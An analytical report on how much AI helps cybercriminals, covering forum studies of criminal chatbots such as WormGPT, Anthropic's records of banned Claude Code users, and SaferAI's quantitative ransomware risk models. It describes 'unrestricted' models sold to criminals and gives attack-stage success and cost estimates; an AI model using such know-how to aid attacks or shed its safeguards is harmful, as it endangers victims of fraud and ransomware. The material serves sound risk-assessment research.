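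The University of Edinburgh quotes Collier as saying that, as far as the researchers can tell, AI is "not delivering them real benefits in their own work". This goes somewhat further than the study, which found that AI saved skilled people time and helped spammers produce more. The University of Strathclyde describes the change as "an evolution rather than a revolution", which fits the evidence better. Both universities see a more immediate danger in companies adopting poorly secured AI systems.

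### WormGPT and its imitators

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT. The sellers typically promise a model that has no safeguards and knows a lot about hacking. Newspapers and security companies gave these products a lot of attention, but Hughes and colleagues found little discussion of anyone using them successfully. Interest had been declining since early 2024, and WormGPT appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any time.

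In a message that the researchers lightly reworded, one developer called the product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone can download.

Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes how the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University analyzed the leaked source code of another service. The service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. It answered questions by retelling public articles about cybersecurity. Its advertisements promised automatic scanning and self-changing viruses, but neither feature existed. Over 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. Access to services of this kind sells for $60 to $700.

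Other forum studies found a small market full of doubtful products. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied 163 threads from January to July 2025. Users named 27 criminal AI products, but 21 came up only once or twice, and experienced users dismissed several as scams. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found only 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted products such as WormGPT. In the rest, users who knew about language models explained how to run one at home instead of paying for a criminal service.

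Reports from security companies are mixed. In a talk covered by Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*, Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. There may well be more of these tools on sale in 2026 than in early 2025, but the leaked service shows why the number on sale is a poor measure of what they add. ReliaQuest, another security company, says that much of the underground market sells access to existing AI rather than new tools, because good attack tools are expensive and hard to build.

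Some of the products probably helped at least a few criminals. CrowdStrike found two ransomware strains with encryption flaws typical of WormGPT's templates, so their developers seem to have used its code. The flaws also suggest that the code wasn't very good.

### Should a useful tool leave a market behind?

Much of the case that AI has changed little rests on Hughes and colleagues finding almost no "secondary market" for AI tools on the forums. This is their term for what usually happens when a tool works, which is that criminals start selling it, along with guides, updates and support. The researchers argue that if AI had transformed botnets or ransomware, such a market should have appeared by now.

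The trade in crypters, which disguise malware so that antivirus programs don't recognize it, shows what criminals were looking for. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) searched about a million posts from the Russian-language forum exploit.in and found 2,949 about this trade, from 2020 to 2025. Sellers updated their crypters, sometimes daily, to keep them working as antivirus programs began to detect them. Customers could buy a single disguised file from a cheap automated service, order custom software or hire a developer on a salary.

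Those 2,949 posts are about 0.3 percent of the million, so an active market can account for very few of a forum's posts. A small number of posts about AI is therefore weak evidence that it isn't useful. The lack of regular customers, updates and satisfied reviews is better evidence.

Criminals have also formed visible markets for AI where it clearly worked. By 2023, one forum seller was offering AI-generated nude images of real women for $1 each. There is also a busy trade in access to mainstream chatbots. Sophos describes sellers of access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok who quickly attracted interest, although forum users were also asking each other for help with basic setup. These cases support the argument because they show that forum users do sell AI services when people want them.

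But criminals don't need to buy from other criminals if an ordinary company offers something just as good. Hughes and colleagues noticed that when people asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces in a humanlike way, other users told them to use a mainstream company's agent. The attackers who broke into online retailers in the autumn of 2026 ran their agents with free, open-source programs and needed no underground AI product.

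How strongly the missing market counts against AI's usefulness depends on how likely a useful tool would be to create a market. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that AI is a major help to ransomware gangs. The analyst also assumes that a visible market would have an 80 percent chance of appearing if AI is a major help, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. Finding no market then lowers the probability that AI is a major help from 50 to 18 percent.

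Now suppose gangs can get most of what they need from ordinary AI companies, so that even if AI gave them a major benefit, there would be only a 30 percent chance of a visible market. Finding no market then lowers the probability of a major benefit only to 44 percent. The lack of a market is fairly good evidence about products like WormGPT, which exist to be sold to criminals, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose agents.

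### People the forums don't show

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that private groups and larger operations may behave differently, but they expect useful methods to spread from these groups to the open forums. This happened with Mirai after its author posted the source code.

Dupont and colleagues partly tested this objection, because their 21 forums included some that require an invitation or careful vetting. They found curiosity and doubt there too, and judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in early 2025. But they also found more ambitious offers, such as an advertisement on exploit.in for an AI system that would phone victims in several languages. The forum opened a section for AI that March. The advertisement doesn't prove that the system worked, and Dupont and colleagues warn that users may keep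 their most valuable knowledge to themselves.

A study of Dread, a large dark web forum, shows how quiet people can be about AI in the later stages of a crime. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities by their role in fraud and counted those posts and comments that used an AI-related term:

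| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's total |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out bank fraud | 3 | 0.05% |
| Cashing out | 5 | 0.04% |

The communities for the last two stages are small, but their size doesn't explain the low number of AI mentions. If people there had mentioned AI as often as people did across all nine communities, there would have been about 52 mentions instead of 8. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has had little effect on these stages.

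A word count can't support such a strong conclusion. The search terms included "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" but not "AI" by itself, so the count misses anyone who wrote only that they had used AI. More importantly, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to a victim has little reason to mention it when asking how to launder the money.

By contrast, Gressel and colleagues found through interviews that ChatGPT was used daily inside scam compounds. Managers there handed out collections of prompts that had worked well, and some gangs had their own AI specialists. Hughes and colleagues expected to see similar guides and support for sale, but the gangs kept theirs in-house. Romance scams are a different business from bank fraud, but the interviews show that AI use can become routine in a large criminal industry with little sign of it on the forums.

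Hacking forums are even less informative about intelligence services, which don't need to sell their tools or impress strangers. A lack of AI products there isn't evidence against Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 or Google's account of the North Korean group APT45.

Successful criminals may also stay silent because they don't want competition. Hughes and colleagues reply that someone who had mastered AI could gain status by demonstrating it and money by selling lessons. This is plausible for small-time fraudsters, who often sell a method once it stops earning much, but less plausible for someone whose method still works. One forum user similarly said that the few people who succeed with AI-generated influencers would never want to draw attention to their work.

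A decline in discussion can be a sign that people are using AI successfully. Discussion of using AI to write articles was heaviest soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because people had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to ask. Discussion of WormGPT and similar products also declined, but probably because they weren't much use. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only by reading the threads. There was no early burst of shared tips about using AI for ransomware, which makes it less likely that people are doing so successfully without discussing it, at least among those who use open forums.

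### How a language model skewed the sample

Hughes and colleagues nearly got a misleading result from their own use of AI. They asked a language model to sort all 97,895 threads, and it labeled 2.7 percent as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. About four in five of these were relevant, but the model's more detailed labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong.

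The threads the model picked were also longer and more detailed than the random ones, and overwhelmingly about vibe coding. Someone who read only those would have thought that AI coding dominated the forums. The random samples showed other uses, including some that were far more common but missing from the model's selection because the researchers hadn't thought to ask about them.

This warning also applies to the 2026 findings. The language model supplied 548 of the 575 threads in the later sample, so at most 27 came only from the other methods. This may make the shift to vibe coding look larger than it was. The shift probably did happen, though, because a separate keyword search also found a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026.

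Dupont and colleagues also used an AI search tool. They asked it how people were discussing AI and its malicious uses, got 12,707 threads and kept 163. They excluded threads about sexual images and automated cryptocurrency investing, among others. Their study can show what interested users thought of AI, but not how common AI was in cybercrime or how much it mattered in the cheap moneymaking schemes where Hughes and colleagues found the most adoption.

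### Why do company records look so different?

Four fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, while the forum researchers found little use of agents before 2026. The main reason for the difference is probably that Anthropic's records included only people who used AI. Suppose there are 100,000 active cybercriminals and 1,000 of them use a coding agent. A researcher who picks criminals at random would find that about 1 percent use one. A company that bans 800 of those 1,000 would find that all of its banned users used one. Both figures would be correct, but neither would measure how much the agent helped.

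The two kinds of evidence also come from different moments. Anthropic sees a beginner ask for malware and perhaps receive some code, which it would record as a serious misuse of its model. A week later, the same person may complain on a forum that the code doesn't work, and a reader there would count the attempt as a failure. If a skilled programmer gets code that helps, Anthropic sees that code, but the programmer may never mention it on a forum.

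Forum users also spend much of their time on spam, advertising tricks and small frauds, which wouldn't appear in a study of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Much of their AI use was for ordinary code, which an AI company might have no reason to flag.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The forum data end in July 2026, two months before the campaigns against online retailers. In November, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found criminals running attack campaigns with autonomous agents. If such agents are spreading to ordinary criminals, forum users should by now be asking for help with the open-source programs that run them, comparing what a break-in costs, and selling the access they gain. Researchers could look for these posts in a random sample of threads from the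 autumn of 2026, even if no new product like WormGPT has gone on sale.

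## Can the effect of AI be modeled where it has not been measured?

Researchers can estimate AI's effect by splitting an attack into parts, estimating each part with and without AI, and multiplying the results. They need estimates because no one can run a trial in which real gangs extort real companies with and without AI. The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out its general method. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

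Each of the nine risk models starts with a scenario, made up of an attacker, a target and a method. The researchers then split the harm into four factors:

Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate the factors first with little or no AI and then with AI. The difference is AI's marginal risk in that scenario.

### Ransomware without AI

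One of the nine covers gangs of about ten people with around $1 million to spend. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing system, then steal and encrypt the data.

Nobody has a list of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated that there are about ten. They assumed that ransomware services have about 700 affiliates, 200 of which are ten-person groups. They estimated that 40 percent of these groups attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the groups left get in through a software flaw.

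| Factor | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Given only for each step |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |

The average ransom is low because only 30 percent of victims are assumed to pay. An attack succeeds only if all nine of its steps work, so the chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of each step. For example, the gang has a 60 percent chance of getting in, a 50 percent chance of running its code and a 70 percent chance of gaining wider permissions. The later steps are mostly easier, but the chance of completing all nine is only 6.4 percent.

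Expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. This estimate is very uncertain. Even if every other number were right, it would be $10 million with one gang instead of ten, and $410 million with 40.

Some of the inputs are also uncertain. In the reports that Murray and colleagues cite, the share of ransomware attacks involving data theft ranges from 30 to 96 percent. If 80 percent of the gangs both stole and encrypted data, instead of 40 percent, the estimated harm would double.

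The 200 attempts are a compromise between three estimates. Ten people could probably manage about 150 a year. Records of past attacks suggest 350, and a gang that needs one ransom a month to survive would have to make 400. But the last two estimates assume that 10 percent of attempts succeed, which conflicts with the 6.4 percent success rate in the same risk model. At that rate, they would be roughly 550 and 625, both above the top of the range in the table.

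Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with real payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. An industry estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which suggests the baseline is roughly the right size. However, a risk model with twice as many attempts and half the success rate would match the payments equally well.

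### From a test score to uplift

SaferAI used a Bayesian network to add the effect of AI. This is a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain quantity, such as the number of gangs, and an arrow means that one quantity depends on another. Each box contains the probabilities of its possible values for every state of the boxes that point to it, so when an analyst changes one box, a computer can recalculate the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, also uses Bayesian networks, to help set limits on the risk.

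In SaferAI's networks, an analyst changes the box for the AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. They asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty.

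SaferAI approached 43 human experts, and nine answered these questions for the ransomware scenario above. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor at each level of difficulty, discussed their answers and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiplied them, to show how widely the total could vary.

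With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by top state hackers and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They also had the simulated experts estimate the small-company ransomware scenario:

| AI available to the gangs | Most common total per year | 90 percent range |
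|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves every problem in both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The baseline of $102 million is the product of single best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result in a very lopsided set of simulations, whose average is higher. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. The human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

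The two scenarios in which harm fell are partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts did think that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as costs, SaferAI calculates the average as:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

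Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $8 million, with an average of $2 million. If a simulated expert also thinks $1 million is most likely with AI, but gives a range of zero to $2 million, the average falls to $1 million. AI then appears to halve the damage, although the most likely amount is the same.

### How small changes multiply

Suppose AI leads to 1.2 times as many attackers, each making twice as many attempts, with 1.1 times the success rate. If the harm per success stays the same, expected harm rises by a factor of 1.2 × 2 × 1.1, or 2.64. The ransomware baseline of $102 million would become about $270 million.

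SaferAI uses logarithms to divide such an increase among its factors, because the logarithms of the factors add up to the logarithm of the total. By this method, the extra attempts here account for 71 percent of the increase, the extra attackers for 19 percent and the better success rate for 10 percent. In SaferAI's own results, no factor was the main cause in all nine scenarios.

Modest gains at each step of an attack multiply in the same way. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely estimate of the chance of getting in rose from 60 to 66 percent with late-2025 AI. Their estimates also rose for running code (50 to 61 percent), gaining permissions (70 to 76), moving between machines (65 to 70), and the final encryption (80 to 82). With the other four steps unchanged, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 6.4 to about 10.4 percent. This is a rough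 illustration, since multiplying most likely values isn't strictly valid.

Errors multiply too. If an analyst overestimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the success rate by 25 percent each, the estimated harm will be almost twice what it should be.

### Which stages are worth making cheaper?

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is a way to find stages of an attack that take a lot of resources and that AI might let attackers complete with fewer. Rodriguez and colleagues examined at least 12,000 instances of AI use, which show what attackers wanted help with but not how often the help worked.

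Ten of Google's own offensive security experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google specialist would need, without AI, for each stage of 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and the SolarWinds intrusion. The estimates were meant to show which stages take the most time and money.

| Stage | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the malware or exploit | 35.9% |
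| Researching the target | 19.2% |
| Carrying out the final goal, such as stealing data | 17.6% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 9.8% |
| Delivering the attack | 8.3% |
| Controlling the hijacked machines | 6.4% |
| Installing the malware | 3.2% |

If AI made preparing the malware or exploit ten times cheaper, the whole attack would cost 32 percent less, and the same budget would pay for almost 1.5 times as many attacks. Making installation of the malware ten times cheaper would save less than 3 percent, because installation accounts for only 3.2 percent of the attack's total cost.

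Improvements in success rate are limited in a similar way. A stage that already works 90 percent of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.11, while one that works 10 percent of the time could improve tenfold. An analyst needs to check both cost and success rate, because a stage can be cheap to attempt and still be where most attacks fail.

These shares come from some of the most damaging attacks since 2010, so they probably don't fit ordinary crime. A ransomware affiliate can rent the malware and may spend a much larger share of the budget on working by hand inside the victim's network. AI that chooses the next command might therefore save that criminal much more than AI that writes malware.

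Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in their tests, but they didn't measure savings in money either. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40 percent) and lowest for exploiting flaws (about 6 percent). Estimating an attacker's costs from these rates still takes judgment.

### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

SaferAI's method is probably weakest in the step from test scores to real attackers. In the ransomware scenario, the researchers used Cybench to estimate how well AI would help a gang negotiate a ransom, because Cybench includes encryption puzzles and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. They acknowledge that the benchmark is a poor fit. Neither of SaferAI's two benchmarks tests persuasion, yet phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift from late-2025 AI of all nine scenarios.

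SaferAI also had to simplify the scores. The best AI it knew of on BountyBench had found five of 47 flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks of all the flaws in order, starting with the easiest, for as long as the total stayed within 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would make 120, so they treated the AI as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. In fact it had found only two of those 14, along with three harder ones.

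The scores are also out of date. SaferAI's "state of the art" setting dates from October 2025, and newer models have since beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. The setting in which AI solves every problem is therefore probably closer to what attackers could use today. That is the highest setting in SaferAI's networks, so they can't represent any further improvement.

Experts also disagreed about what a very capable AI would change. Some thought that it would bring in new ransomware gangs, which could reuse old ransomware code. Others replied that the main barrier to becoming an affiliate isn't technical, since LockBit demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from newcomers. Some expected more attempts because AI would speed up the slowest technical work, while others thought that gangs would limit their attacks to avoid attracting the police. Higher AI scores on hacking tests can't settle either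 dispute. A trial like RAND's could replace some of the guesses about success rates with measurements, but not the guesses about how many criminals would join in.

The baseline may not be free of AI either. Much of the data on ransomware comes from 2024 and 2025, when some criminals were already using chatbots. Murray and colleagues assume that any AI in the baseline couldn't solve even the easiest problems they used, but GPT-4o solved five of the 40 puzzles in Cybench (12.5 percent). If AI had already raised the baseline, the estimated uplift is too low.

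Costs can also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI. In one survey that SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from ransomware across companies of all sizes fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. A baseline from the wrong year could therefore hide a substantial uplift or make one appear where there is none.

### When attackers and defenders react

SaferAI's risk models are static, so a change in one factor doesn't cause attackers or defenders to change the others. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's plain-language account of the work, one critic argued that this leaves out some of the most important effects. Many more criminals may attempt attacks if they become more profitable, and companies will improve their defenses if they lose too much money. In the earlier example, if defenders halved the success rate, harm would rise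 by a factor of 1.32 instead of 2.64.

The critic would rather show experts everything known about a new AI and ask them to estimate the total damage directly, since they could then take such reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different attack when asked a broad one. The critic answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they disagree about the risk model, which the organizers chose.

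Estimating each factor separately lets readers see where the overall estimate comes from and correct a bad input, such as the number of attempts in the ransomware scenario. A direct estimate might be more accurate, but it would be harder to check. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare the results. It also plans to add more realistic hacking tests and incident trackers, and says its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its work.

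SaferAI hopes that its work will develop as nuclear safety did. In 1975, American regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the numbers, and the regulators partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had correctly found that events that seemed minor were a larger danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such events. A risk model can therefore help find neglected dangers before its totals are reliable.

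### A forecast about worms

Nobody seems to have checked SaferAI's uplift estimates against later attacks. This would be hard because the ransomware baseline implies only about 128 successful attacks a year worldwide, and no public count separates attacks of that exact kind from other ransomware. Even if AI doubled the number, the increase could easily go unnoticed among thousands of other ransomware incidents.

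GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* makes a forecast that is easier to check. It considers worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, and identifies the attacker's main bottleneck as getting an exploit that works on widely used software, gives extensive control of the machine and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. In a small survey, security experts and skilled forecasters estimated how the risk would change if AI that could develop such exploits became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

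Even this forecast is hard to test with a single year. If the chance of such a worm rose from 5 to 15 percent, the year would still probably pass without one, which would be little evidence of whether the experts were right. The forecast also applies only if the capability was widely available, which people could dispute afterward. Researchers would learn more quickly from forecasts of frequent events, such as how many online shops an AI agent breaches per hundred attempts.
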